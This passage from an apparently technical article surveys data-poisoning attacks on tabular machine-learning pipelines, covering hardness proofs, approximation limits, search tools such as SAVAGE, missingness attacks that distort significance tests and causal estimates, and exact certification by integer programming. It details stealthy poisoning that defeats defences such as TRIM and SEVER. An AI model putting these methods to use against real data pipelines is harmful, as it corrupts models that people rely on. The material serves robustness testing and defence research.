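The proof works without the assumption that one modified row gives full control. If the sub-classifiers use the nearest neighbour, the attacker can overwrite a row with a copy of the test row labelled minus, and every sub-classifier with that row in its sample will vote minus. So the attack problem is NP-hard for an ordinary learner and a single test row, when the instance specifies which rows each sample contains. The same reduction also confirms the paper's claim that it is NP-hard to find the fewest rows that reach more than half of the sub-classifiers.

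In practice, Chen and colleagues could still compute exact answers for two tabular datasets, Bank and Electricity. A commercial solver took at most about 100 seconds with about 35,000 training rows, 10,000 test rows, and 20 or 40 sub-classifiers. The exact problem took too long for two image datasets with ten classes, so they split the test set into small groups, solved each group separately, and added up the results, which still gives a valid limit on the damage.

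They also propose hash bagging, which assigns rows to samples with hash functions so that samples from the same function never overlap. At the smallest budget they tested on Bank with 20 sub-classifiers, hash bagging guaranteed 9,718 of the 10,000 predictions and ordinary bagging guaranteed 4,449. They also call the integer program for hash bagging NP-hard, but the vertex-cover reduction doesn't apply to it. That program limits how many sub-classifiers the attacker can control within each group of non-overlapping samples. With one test row, counting the votes in each group solves it, so any hardness must come from having many test rows.

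## Finding the cases that are easy to solve or approximate

An attacker may need to change only three cells or spoil one prediction, or may be satisfied with an attack that does nearly as much damage as the best one. Any of these can make a hard problem easy, so a hardness proof has to be rechecked for the narrower or looser version.

### Small budgets

Suppose a table has 1,000 yes/no cells that the attacker can flip. With at most three flips, the number of options, including doing nothing, is

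1 + 1,000 + 499,500 + 166,167,000 = 166,667,501.

If an attacker flips exactly three labels in a training set of 1,000 rows, there are about 166 million possible attacks. If it takes a millisecond to retrain the model and measure the damage, one computer can try them all in about 46 hours. With exactly 30 flips there are about 2.4 × 10⁵⁷ possible attacks, far too many to try.

For a fixed budget of b flips among N cells, the number of options grows roughly as Nᵇ. This is polynomial in N, so trying every option takes polynomial time if the pipeline does. A hardness proof for yes/no cells must therefore use a budget that grows with the table, as the nearest-neighbour construction does with its n + 1 edits. In practice, trying every option can be impractical even with a small fixed budget, since ten flips among 1,000 cells already give about 2.6 × 10²³ options.

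A small budget only helps in this way if it counts cells and each cell has few possible values. A budget of one row can still allow edits in every column, which is why the problem is hard even with a single row in the nearest-neighbour construction and in the row-insertion proof by Vartanian and colleagues. If a cell accepts any number from a wide range, we also need to show which values are worth trying.

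### Blanking cells in a naive Bayes table

*Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data* (Bian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who deletes values from a table. A naive Bayes classifier scores each label by multiplying the label's share of the training rows by one fraction per column, the share of that label's rows that have the same value as the test row in that column. It predicts the label with the highest score. The method is called "naive" because it treats the columns as independent within each label.

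Suppose a bank has nine old loans, and the applicant is a homeowner with a salary. Of the four borrowers who repaid, two own a home and three have a salary. Of the five who defaulted, one owns a home and two have a salary. The scores are

repaid: 4/9 × 2/4 × 3/4 = 1.5/9
defaulted: 5/9 × 1/5 × 2/5 = 0.4/9

so the model predicts that the applicant will repay.

The attacker wants to blank the fewest cells needed to make the prediction depend on how they are filled. This is a weaker goal than causing a wrong prediction, since a pipeline that always fills blanks with the most common value might still give the right label.

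Comparing each label's lowest and highest possible scores shows whether an attack has succeeded, without trying every way of filling the blanks. A label's score is lowest when every blank in its rows is filled with a value that differs from the test row's, and highest when every blank is filled with the test row's value. The prediction is safe exactly when one label's lowest score is above every other label's highest score. This check takes about as long as training the model.

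Blanking a set of cells works if changing their values could change the prediction, so the attacker looks for the fewest changes that could do so. A change helps if it makes the borrower on a defaulted loan more like the applicant, or the borrower on a repaid loan less like the applicant. In either case, the best column to change is the one with the fewest matches, because adding or removing one match has the largest effect there. The table shows the repaid score minus the defaulted score, multiplied by nine.

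| Cells changed | Defaulted loans only | Repaid loans only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| 3 | −0.3 | not needed |

The best attack blanks the home-ownership cells of the two homeowners who repaid.

Bian and colleagues prove that the attacker never needs to mix the two kinds of change. Each change to the winning label's rows reduces the difference by the same amount, while each change to the rival label's rows reduces it by at least as much as the one before. So if a mixed attack works, an attack using only one kind should work without changing more cells. Their algorithm tries each kind separately for each rival label, in time proportional to rows × columns × labels.

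The proof assumes that the attacker never runs out of cells to change, which isn't always true. Take 100 rows labelled A and ten labelled B, with two columns. Among the A rows, 24 match the test row in the first column and 42 in the second. Among the B rows, nine match in the first column and all ten in the second. Multiplied by the number of rows, the scores are 10.08 for A and 9 for B. Only one B cell is left to change, and changing it raises B's score to 10, which is still below A's. Each change to an A row lowers A's score by at most 0.42, so B needs three changes to overtake A if the attacker changes only A rows. Changing one A cell and one B cell gives 9.66 for A and 10 for B, so two changes are enough.

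The program can fix this by calculating, for each possible number of changes to the rival's rows, how many changes to the winner's rows are still needed, then keeping the smallest total. The search still takes polynomial time, so the claim that poisoning one test row is easy holds.

In experiments on ten public datasets with 918 to 568,630 rows, the algorithm blanked fewer cells than two randomised methods, one that picked cells at random and one that made the same two kinds of change as the algorithm but in random order. The share of cells the algorithm needed to blank varied widely between datasets and was much lower for fitness-club records than for wine-quality records.

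### Several test rows at once

With several test rows, one blank can affect more than one prediction, and choosing the blanks becomes a vertex cover problem. Bian and colleagues prove that this version is NP-complete for any fixed number of columns that is three or more.

The example has six test rows, which represent the edges of a graph with vertices a to e. The values f₁ to f₆ are fillers, each used in only one test row.

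| Test row | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | f₁ |
| 2 | c | b | f₂ |
| 3 | c | d | f₃ |
| 4 | a | d | f₄ |
| 5 | f₅ | d | e |
| 6 | a | f₆ | e |

In the training rows labelled plus, each letter appears once and each filler appears 100 times. In the rows labelled minus, each letter and each filler appears once. Extra rows with unrelated values make the two labels equally common, so the prediction depends only on the products of these counts. For test row 1, the product is 1 × 1 × 100 = 100 for plus and 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 for minus, so the model predicts plus.

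If the attacker blanks the only a among the plus rows, the count of a in those rows can fall to zero, and so can the plus score of test rows 1, 4 and 6. Blanking a, b and d in the plus rows makes all six predictions depend on how the blanks are filled. Two blanks are not enough. Test rows 4, 5 and 6 form a triangle on a, d and e, so affecting all three requires blanking two of those letters, which leaves test row 2 unaffected.

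The large filler counts rule out other attacks. Suppose the attacker has four blanks, one fewer than the number of letters, and leaves both letters of a test row alone. The minus product can then reach at most 2 × 2 × 3 = 12, and the plus product can't fall below 96. To affect a test row, the attacker has to blank one of its two letters, so the minimum number of blanks needed equals the size of the smallest vertex cover.

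The general proof uses graphs in which every vertex has the same number of edges, d. It colours the vertices with d colours so that neighbours always differ, and gives each colour a column. (The printed number of extra minus rows is wrong, but the right number follows from the requirement that the two labels be equally common.)

Although the problem is NP-complete, tables of this kind are manageable for moderate budgets. The attacker has to blank one of the two letters in each test row whose prediction is still safe, so a search can pick any such row, try each letter in turn, and repeat. With a budget of 30, the search has at most 2³⁰ branches, or about 1.1 billion, even if the graph has 1,000 vertices. Listing every way to choose 30 of those vertices would give 2.4 × 10⁵⁷ options. Other naive Bayes tables might not allow this shortcut.

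Bian and colleagues also offer a quick method for several test rows, which solves each row separately and blanks every cell it finds. This always works but can blank more cells than necessary; in the example, it might blank all five letters when three are enough. In their experiments, it still beat the randomised methods on most datasets.

### Inserting keys into a regression

An attacker making numeric edits may also have only a few candidates worth trying. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) studies a model used in learned indexes, which are database structures that predict where a key is stored. The training table has one row per key, with the key as the feature and its rank in sorted order as the label. The model is a straight line, and larger errors make searches slower.

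The attacker inserts unused whole numbers between the smallest and largest keys to maximize the mean squared error of the refitted line. Each insertion raises the rank of all larger keys by one.

Sato and colleagues prove that the best single insertion is always next to an existing key. As the inserted key moves through the gap between two neighbouring keys, no ranks change, and the error either rises, falls, or falls and then rises. The error is therefore largest at one end of the gap. With n keys, the attacker needs to check at most 2(n − 1) insertions, however wide the gaps are.

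In one example, the keys are 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39. There are 31 unused numbers between them, but only 11 candidates.

| Inserted keys | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| none | 0.1281 |
| 37 | 0.2977 |
| 12 | 0.2984 |
| 12, then 10 | 0.5600 |
| 37 and 38 | 0.6018 |

A greedy attacker, who adds the best available key at each step, starts with 12 because it is slightly better than 37, then adds 10. The best pair is 37 and 38, which the attacker ruled out by choosing 12. The paper that proposed this greedy method reported that it matched brute force on every dataset tested.

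For larger budgets, Sato and colleagues prove that every inserted key in the best attack touches an existing key, either directly or through a chain of other inserted keys. With 50 keys and five insertions, this leaves at most 87,541,245 candidates, compared with about 6 trillion without this restriction if the keys span 1,000 whole numbers. The search takes polynomial time for any fixed number of insertions, but not when that number grows with the table. The analysis leaves open whether a faster exact method exists in that case.

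The greedy method usually comes close to the best attack. In 3,000 small cases where Sato and colleagues could compute the best attack, the greedy attack always caused at least 93.3% of the maximum error. For tables with 1,000 keys, they instead compared its error with an upper bound on the error any attack could cause. The greedy attack always reached at least 80% of this bound, and 97% on average. Such a bound can show that an attack is nearly the best possible even when nobody knows the best attack.

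### Settling for most of the damage

The loan problem with two applicants was hard because the raises had to add up to an exact total. Suppose there are 100 possible raises and the attacker only needs to get within 1% of the required total. A program can round each raise down to a multiple of one ten-thousandth of that total, then list the rounded totals that some choice of raises can reach. This takes about a million steps. Each rounding error is less than one ten-thousandth of the required total, so 100 of them add up to less than 1% of it. If some choice reaches the required total exactly, the program finds one within 1% of it.

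In the nearest-neighbour construction, by contrast, once the attacker has set z to 0, the model mislabels a test row exactly when its clause is true, so the number of errors equals the number of true clauses. Finding the most damaging attack therefore means solving Max-3-SAT, the problem of making as many clauses of a formula true as possible.

Suppose the attacker sets each yes/no cell by tossing a coin. A clause is false only if all three of its literals are false, which has probability

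1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

Each test row therefore gets the wrong label with probability 7/8. Expected values add even when events are not independent, so the expected number of errors on m test rows is 7m/8. For 400 test rows, that is 350 errors on average, without any search.

The attacker can also guarantee this many errors without relying on luck, by fixing the cells one at a time and always choosing the value that gives the higher expected number of errors. Take the earlier formula with three clauses,

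(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₄) and (x₁ or not x₃ or not x₄).

Before any variable is set, the expected number of errors is 3 × 7/8 = 2.625. Setting x₁ to 1 makes the first and third clauses true and leaves the second true with probability 3/4, so the expected number rises to 2.75. Setting x₁ to 0 would lower it to 2.5. With x₁ at 1, setting x₂ to 0 makes the second clause true, which gives three errors. For each variable, one of the two values keeps the expected number at least as high as before, so choosing that value each time produces an attack that causes at least 7m/8 errors for m clauses.

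### Håstad's theorem

No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee satisfying more than 7/8 of the clauses in a 3-SAT formula unless P = NP. Håstad (2001) proved in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* that, for any fixed ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than 7/8 + ε of the clauses.

Suppose a polynomial-time poisoning algorithm always caused errors on more than 7/8 + ε of the test rows whenever an attack on all of them existed. We could translate a formula into a table, run the algorithm, and count the errors. If all the clauses can be true at once, the count will exceed (7/8 + ε)m. If no assignment makes more than 7/8 + ε of them true, no attack can cause that many errors. The algorithm would therefore solve Håstad's NP-hard problem.

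The exact problem is hard in this construction, but that hardness protects only one-eighth of the test rows. An attacker can do serious damage by spoiling the other seven-eighths, which is easy.

This result needs more than the NP-completeness of 3-SAT, which only makes it hard to tell whether all m clauses can be true or at most m − 1. Håstad's proof creates a much larger gap. Its main step concerns equations of the form "an even number of x, y and z are true". A random assignment satisfies half of them. Håstad shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems where nearly all the equations can hold from systems where barely more than half can.

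Each equation then becomes four clauses, each ruling out one of the four assignments with an odd number of true variables. If the equation holds, all four clauses are true. If it fails, exactly three are. When only half of the equations can hold, the share of true clauses is about

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 7/8.

This argument covers formulas that are almost satisfiable but not fully satisfiable ones, because Gaussian elimination quickly finds a solution when all the equations can hold. Håstad needed a separate, more complicated proof for the fully satisfiable case, which is the case that matters to an attacker who could make every row wrong.

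Some other problems are easier to approximate when a perfect solution exists. *Approximating Satisfiable Satisfiability Problems* gives an algorithm for problems where each constraint can be of any kind but involves only three variables. When all the constraints can be satisfied at once, the algorithm guarantees a better approximation than any polynomial-time algorithm can on unrestricted instances, unless P = NP.

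More computing time may not help much with Max-3-SAT either. The exponential time hypothesis is the assumption that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Under this assumption, *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* (Bafna, Minzer and Vyas, 2024) shows that no algorithm can guarantee a share of 7/8 + ε in time 2^(n/log^C n), which is only slightly less than exponential. Here C is a constant that depends on ε.

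A large gap can also keep a hardness proof valid under random noise. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, turns a formula with m clauses into a neural network whose maximum output is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true at once. An input of 1/2 everywhere gives −m/6, so the middle values that broke earlier constructions don't help. By Håstad's theorem, it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true from those where at most 9/10 can. The maximum outputs in these two cases differ by at least m/30, so the gap grows with the formula. Soltanalian adds a small random error to every weight and shows that it changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% for 64 clauses. This result concerns inputs to a fixed network, but a poisoning proof with a similar gap might also hold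 when the table is noisy.

### Other attacks have other limits

The 7/8 figure is specific to Max-3-SAT, and an attack problem based on another hard problem can have a different limit. Artelt and colleagues prove that, for the problem of changing a model's input, even an exponentially large approximation factor is NP-hard to achieve.

The limit for vertex cover is a factor of 2. A simple algorithm achieves this factor by repeatedly picking an uncovered edge and adding both of its ends to the cover until no uncovered edges remain. Every cover contains at least one end of each chosen edge, so the result is at most twice as large as the smallest cover. Håstad showed that getting within any factor below 7/6 is NP-hard. Khot and Regev later showed that every fixed factor below 2 would be NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture were true. The conjecture concerns approximate solutions to systems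 of constraints on pairs of variables. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes OpenAI's proof of the conjecture, released in October 2026 with a certificate from the proof checker Lean.

The same limit applies to some poisoning problems. In the corrected label-flipping table and the bagging reduction from the previous section, the smallest number of edits equals the size of the smallest vertex cover. The naive Bayes construction also works for any graph with at least three vertices if the table has one column per vertex. Getting within any fixed factor below 2 of the fewest edits is therefore NP-hard in all three problems. On other tables the limit could be worse, because taking both ends of an edge relies on the structure of these tables.

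A reduction can also start from a problem that is hard to approximate and produce one that is easy to approximate. The largest independent set in a graph is NP-hard to approximate even very roughly, but near-optimal attacks are easy to find on the row-insertion tables that Vartanian and colleagues build from it. For a graph with d vertices, an attacker who enters −1/(2d) in every column causes errors on all d copies of every edge row without looking at the graph. With 100 vertices and 1,000 edges, that is 100,000 errors, and no attack can cause more than 100,100. The proof shows that the best attack is hard to find, but this one comes within 0.1% of it.

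## Searching for damaging corruptions in practice

Attackers and people testing how fragile a pipeline is rarely need the best possible attack. They can use a heuristic, a search method that often finds good solutions but doesn't guarantee the best one. The search retrains the model on each edited table and measures the damage, so any attack it reports has been shown to work. The worst allowed attack does at least as much damage, so the measured damage is a lower bound on the worst case. An upper bound requires a robustness certificate.

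Suppose a search finds an attack that causes 12 errors on 100 test rows, and a certificate proves that no allowed attack causes more than 30. The answer to the attack-design problem is then yes for a damage target of 10 errors and no for a target of 40. For a target of 20, the answer is unknown until someone finds a better attack or proves a tighter certificate. If the problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can close this gap on every table, but the gap may still be small on a particular one.

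### Errors that follow a pattern

Zhu and colleagues built SAVAGE (short for Sensitivity Analysis Via Automatic Generation of Errors) to test pipelines against errors that could plausibly arise by accident. Many robustness tests delete cells at random, but real gaps tend to be systematic. In 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 incomplete columns, the other columns usually predicted which cells were blank. The predictions had an F1 score above 0.9 for 91% of the incomplete columns. (F1 combines the share of predicted blanks that are correct with the share of actual blanks that the prediction catches, and 1 is perfect.)

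SAVAGE therefore describes a corruption with a dependency graph and a pattern instead of choosing cells one by one. The graph records which columns influence where errors occur, and the pattern gives a range of values for each of those columns. In one example, whether a repayment record goes missing depends on the applicant's demographic group, the true outcome and a random number. The pattern selects minority applicants whose applications were rejected, and the corruption blanks the repayment value for 95% of them, leaving every other row unchanged.

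This scheme covers missing values, wrong labels and selection bias, in which whole rows disappear. Each search handles one error type and one column at a time. The budget limits the expected share of rows affected, and the user can exclude patterns that seem unrealistic.

SAVAGE's corruptions must follow a short rule, so its edit set is much narrower than those in the hardness proofs, where the attacker may fill the editable cells in any combination. An attacker who can blank the same number of cells freely can do at least as much damage, so the damage SAVAGE finds is also a lower bound for that attacker.

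### Beam search and Bayesian tuning

A table with n columns has 2ⁿ sets of columns that a pattern could use, or about a million for 20 columns. SAVAGE explores them with beam search. It tries each column alone, keeps the few that hurt the model most, extends each of these with one more column, and again keeps the best few. It stops when a round brings no improvement or the patterns reach a size limit. With 20 columns, a beam of five and patterns of up to four columns, this means testing at most

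20 + 5 × 19 + 5 × 18 + 5 × 17 = 290 sets.

For each set, SAVAGE still has to choose the ranges and the share of matching rows to corrupt. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial based on the results of earlier ones. After a few random trials, it separates the settings that did the most damage from the rest and estimates how likely each setting is in each group. It then tries a setting that is likely among the most damaging and unlikely among the rest, and updates the estimates.

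SAVAGE reruns the pipeline for every trial, so it needs no gradients and can test pipelines that include imputation, outlier removal or decision trees. These reruns take up most of its running time.

Beam search can miss a damaging corruption if its parts are harmless alone. Suppose a pattern on columns A and B together would ruin the model, but a pattern on either one has no effect. If enough other columns do slight damage by themselves, the search drops A and B in the first round and may never combine them. A tester can widen the beam, but no fixed width prevents this on every table.

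### Pruning, and whether the problem is NP-hard

SAVAGE also saves time by requiring every missing-value pattern to include the label and the column under attack. Zhu and colleagues tested this requirement on a table of 4,700 employee records used to predict resignations. They tuned a corruption for every possible dependency graph, with and without the requirement, and recorded the fall in AUC.

As in the credit-scoring results, AUC (the area under the ROC curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive row above a random negative one. The ROC curve plots the share of positive rows caught against the share of negative rows wrongly flagged.

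| Fall in AUC | All graphs | Graphs left after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| under 0.08 | 4,885 | 1,250 |
| 0.08 to 0.16 | 514 | 375 |
| 0.16 to 0.24 | 204 | 128 |
| 0.24 or more | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 5,619 | 1,769 |

The rules cut the running time by 68.5% and kept all 16 of the worst graphs, though they lost 76 of the 204 in the next group. This check covers one dataset and one cleaning tool, H2O. On other pipelines, some of the worst patterns might not involve the label.

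Zhu and colleagues neither prove nor claim that SAVAGE's search problem is NP-hard, in either the conference paper or the longer preprint. They argue only that the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of columns, which doesn't establish hardness, as the road-map example showed.

Their limit on the number of columns in a pattern removes one possible source of hardness. In a table with N rows, a range on one column can pick out at most about N²/2 different groups of rows. With at most three columns per pattern, the number of groups is polynomial in N, so any NP-hardness in choosing the group would have to come from patterns with many columns. There are still far too many groups to try them all, since a table with 45,000 rows could have up to 10²⁷ groups for each choice of three columns.

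### How much damage SAVAGE found

The main comparison uses Adult, a table of about 45,000 census records from which a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The pipeline cleans the data with BoostClean before training. SAVAGE could only blank cells in this comparison, although it also supports label errors and selection bias. Two gradient-based poisoning attacks, Back Gradient and Gradient Cancelling, edited feature values. A random baseline tried 100 corruptions and kept the most damaging one. The table shows the average AUC over five runs after each attack, for three shares of corrupted rows.

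| Model and attack | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, random | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression, Back Gradient | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Logistic regression, Gradient Cancelling | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Logistic regression, SAVAGE | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Neural network, random | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Neural network, Back Gradient | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Neural network, Gradient Cancelling | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
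| Neural network, SAVAGE | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

At 10% corruption, the logistic regression attacked by SAVAGE ranks a random high earner above a random low earner only 58% of the time (an AUC of 0.58). An AUC below 0.5 means the model gets the order wrong more often than right. For logistic regression, SAVAGE's advantage is largest at small corruption budgets and almost disappears at 50%.

The comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the search, because the attacks also differ in what they edit and which rows they pick. Zhu and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the gradient-based attacks mainly to their random choice of rows, which ignores vulnerable groups. SAVAGE tunes each corruption on the same test rows it uses to report the damage. This gives a valid lower bound on the damage to those rows, but an attacker without them might achieve less.

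The choice of columns made a large difference. In another test on Adult, with half the rows corrupted, the researchers replaced beam search with 100 randomly chosen graphs and tuned each one as before. With mean imputation, the most damaging of these left logistic regression with an AUC of 0.80, while beam search brought it down to 0.39. With nearest-neighbour imputation, the AUCs were 0.80 and 0.67.

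Filling blanks with the column's median was consistently worse than using the mean, although statisticians usually consider the median more robust. In a yes/no column, a few deletions can switch the median from one value to the other. Suppose 52 of 100 rows hold 1 and 48 hold 0. Blanking five of the 1s leaves 47 ones and 48 zeros, so the median falls from 1 to 0 and the pipeline fills all five blanks with the wrong value. The mean falls only from 0.52 to about 0.49.

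SAVAGE also broke the statistical guarantee of conformal prediction, a method that gives each prediction a range meant to contain the true value with a chosen probability. On a diabetes dataset with 442 rows, a version designed for missing data achieved its target of 95% coverage on clean data, but coverage fell to 89% when SAVAGE blanked about a fifth of one column. The guarantee assumes that missing values don't depend on the label once the other columns are known, and SAVAGE's patterns violate that assumption.

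These searches are practical to run. SAVAGE took less than 20 minutes on a sample of 30,000 mortgage applications, even with slow cleaning tools. It saved time by choosing columns with a faster pipeline and then tuning the corruption on the real one. A full search on all 3.2 million applications would take an estimated 17.8 hours, but a search on a 1% sample found patterns that lowered the AUC on the full table by more than 0.15.

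### Hiding true values

SAVAGE looks for plausible errors, but a malicious data supplier can use missing values in the same way. Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Missing Data Remediation Strategies Using Adversarial Missingness Attacks*, study an attacker who can hide cells but not change or add them. Every value left in the table is true, so checks for false or unusual entries won't detect the attack.

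A table with N rows and d columns has 2^(N×d) possible sets of hidden cells. The attacker avoids searching these sets directly by choosing a probability of hiding each cell, which can depend on the values in that row. If the pipeline drops incomplete rows, then on a large table, keeping each row with some probability has nearly the same effect as training on every row weighted by its probability of being kept. These weights can vary smoothly, so the attacker can improve them with gradients. The attacker then hides cells at random according to the resulting probabilities.

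With mean imputation, the fill value also depends on which cells are hidden, and the calculation has to cover every possible combination of gaps in a row. This would take 2ᵈ terms per row if the attacker could hide cells in any column. Koyuncu and colleagues found that hiding cells in one or two well-chosen columns was enough, which leaves at most four combinations. Like SAVAGE, the method is not guaranteed to find the best attack.

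A small example with two features shows why accuracy checks can miss such an attack. Hiding the first feature in 8.4% of the rows rotated the boundary of a logistic regression until it no longer depended on that feature. Accuracy fell by only 0.4%, but the feature's p-value rose to 0.688, far above the usual 0.05 limit for statistical significance, so someone reading the model would conclude that the feature didn't matter.

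The researchers repeated this attack on four public datasets, choosing a highly significant feature in each. Whenever the attacker knew how the pipeline handled missing values, the attack made the feature insignificant. It usually hid between 4.5% and 18.1% of the target column, but on California housing data it hid 40.2% when the pipeline dropped incomplete rows. Hiding the same number of cells at random never worked. MICE, which predicts missing values from the other columns, was the most resistant method, although attacks designed for row-dropping still succeeded against it on two datasets.

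In a second experiment, the attacker distorted a causal estimate. The data cover 11,400 pairs of low-weight twins. Mortality was 16.08% for the heavier twins and 17.69% for the lighter ones, so the true effect of being heavier is −1.61 percentage points. The attacker aimed for an estimate of +10 points and hid values only in the columns for gestational age and the mother's weight gain. The table shows the estimates from four methods, using mean imputation, for attackers who control different shares of the rows. The last column shows the estimates when values are hidden at random.

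| Estimator | All rows | 75% | 50% | 25% | Random gaps, all rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARNet (neural network) | 10.5 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 1.6 | −1.0 |
| T-Net (neural network) | 10.4 | 7.4 | 3.7 | −1.5 | −2.6 |
| Linear model | 9.9 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 2.3 | −1.5 |
| Causal forest | 7.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.5 | −1.4 |

An attacker with access to every row had to hide 7.2% of the cells in the two columns to reverse the sign of every estimate. With access to half the rows, the attacker hid 24.3% of the cells, almost half of those it could access. The search used a logistic regression as a stand-in for all four methods, so the attack worked on models it hadn't been tuned for.

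### Adding rows that look normal

The largest damage may be useless to an attacker if it makes someone discard the table. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore search for rows that maximise

α × damage − (1 − α) × risk of detection,

after rescaling the two terms to comparable sizes. Damage is the regression's squared error on validation rows. With α = 1 the attacker ignores detection, and with α = 0.1 the attacker mostly avoids it.

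The risk term compares the new rows with a regression line fitted to clean data. Let σ be the typical distance of clean rows from that line. Without the ridge penalty, the risk for one new row at distance r is (r² − σ²)²/4. With σ = 1, the risk is 0.25 on the line, 0 at distance 1, and 16 at distance 3. The formula therefore favours rows at the edge of the normal scatter, where they can still pull the line without standing out.

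The search estimates its gradients from a shortened training run. It optimises the new rows in batches and leaves each batch unchanged once it starts the next. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence.

The experiments covered loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and household energy use. Without a defence, stealthier attacks, which had smaller values of α, led to smaller errors. But the stealthy attacks defeated three standard defences. TRIM repeatedly refits the model to the rows with the smallest errors, Huber regression gives less weight to large errors, and SEVER removes rows with unusual gradients. At α = 0.1, most of these defences left linear regression with a larger error than no defence.

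TRIM can increase the damage from poisoning, as a synthetic example shows. The poisoned rows lie close to the clean ones and have already shifted the fitted line towards themselves. TRIM keeps all of them and rejects several clean rows that now seem too far from the line, which shifts it further.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a defence, BayesClean, which rejects rows based on how uncertain a Bayesian regression is about its predictions. It improved on earlier defences when the attacks were stealthy and many rows were poisoned. The search for attacks did not account for any defence, so an attacker who knew the defence might do more damage, and the errors the search caused are lower bounds for defended models as well.

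### Poisoning a table that the model reads

Alparslan attacked the tabular foundation models TabICL and TabPFN by adding a mislabelled copy of the target row, which required no search. These models take the table as input without training on it, so the attack does not change their weights, and removing the poisoned row undoes it at the next prediction.

The attack problem therefore involves no training step. It resembles evasion of a fixed model whose input includes the whole table. An attacker searching for corruptions can score each candidate by running the model once, without retraining. In a hardness proof for one of these models, the weights couldn't depend on the formula, just as the learner can't depend on it in a poisoning proof.

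Success against such a model is weak evidence about a pipeline that retrains, since the same poisoned rows hardly affected Alparslan's logistic regression.

### When a search finds nothing

With half the rows of the Adult data corrupted, SAVAGE lowered the neural network's AUC from about 0.86 to 0.34, while Gradient Cancelling lowered it only to 0.80. A tester who ran only Gradient Cancelling would have missed the far more damaging corruptions and could have concluded that the model was robust.

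Hand-written tests can fail in the same way. The designers of the Shades-of-Null benchmark chose its patterns of missing values based on feature importance and the correlations between features. On an Indian diabetes dataset with 30% of the rows corrupted, a model still had an F1 score of 0.87 under the benchmark's pattern. Zhu and colleagues used SAVAGE to find a pattern that reduced the score to 0.36. The main difference is that SAVAGE let the missing values depend on the label. At a budget of 10%, it blanked values for people who had diabetes, no family history of it and at most two pregnancies, which lowered the F1 score from 0.95 on clean data to 0.81.

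Random testing is especially weak when damaging corruptions are rare. Only 16 of the 5,619 graphs for the employee data lowered the AUC by 0.24 or more, so a random sample of 100 graphs would miss all 16 about 75% of the time. If only one corruption in a billion were damaging, a million random trials would miss them all 99.9% of the time.

A failed search is evidence of safety only if we know something about what the method can miss. Trying every allowed edit misses nothing, and a proven guarantee limits how much damage can be missed. The greedy attack on nearest-neighbour classifiers by Vartanian and colleagues has such a guarantee for k = 1: it achieves at least 63% of the maximum damage if each of its searches runs to the end. If it causes 30 errors, no allowed attack can cause more than 47. SAVAGE, the missingness attack and the stealthy regression attack have no such guarantee, so a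 better search might find much more damage than they do.

### Exact answers by mixed-integer programming

In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) compute both bounds together. They write the edits, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem with continuous variables, yes/no variables and products of variables.

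For label flips, each training row i has a yes/no variable sᵢ that is 1 if the attacker may change it. If the original label is yᵢ, the edited label ỹᵢ, which must be 0 or 1, satisfies

yᵢ(1 − sᵢ) ≤ ỹᵢ ≤ yᵢ(1 − sᵢ) + sᵢ.

When sᵢ = 0, both limits equal yᵢ, so the label can't change. When sᵢ = 1, the limits are 0 and 1, so either label is possible. The budget constraint is that the sᵢ add up to at most n.

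Further equations describe each gradient descent update of the model's weights. In classification, a yes/no variable indicates whether a row contributes to the gradient at that step. The equations contain products of variables because the weights and the training data are both unknown. Each test row has one more yes/no variable for its predicted label, and the objective is to maximise the number of wrong predictions.

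The problem grows quickly. One experiment trains on 80 rows in batches of 20 and passes over the table four times, which makes 16 updates. The basic formulation then has about 500 yes/no variables, 320 of which indicate whether each row contributes in each pass.

The solver uses branch and bound. It temporarily relaxes some conditions, for example by allowing yes/no variables to take fractional values. This can only help the attacker, so the relaxed optimum is an upper bound on the damage. The solver then splits the problem into smaller cases and discards any case whose upper bound is no higher than the damage of the best attack found so far. When the overall upper bound equals that damage, the attack is optimal and the certificate is exact. If time runs out first, the best attack's damage is still a valid lower bound, and the overall upper bound is also still valid. If a heuristic supplies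 a strong attack early, the solver can discard more cases.

Sosnin and colleagues gave each problem one hour and eight processor threads. Their formulation covers neural networks, but all their experiments use linear models.

| Dataset | Training rows | Test rows | Features | Attack solved exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 80 | 20 | 4 | replacing up to 8 rows |
| Diabetes progression | 320 | 89 | 10 | moving 50 numeric labels by up to 0.5 |
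| Half-moons (synthetic) | 100 | 40 | 9, after expansion from 2 | flipping up to 5 labels |

The difficulty depends on more than the size of the budget. The regression on the diabetes data allows 50 edits, but training with squared error can be described without binary variables, which probably makes the problem easier for the solver.

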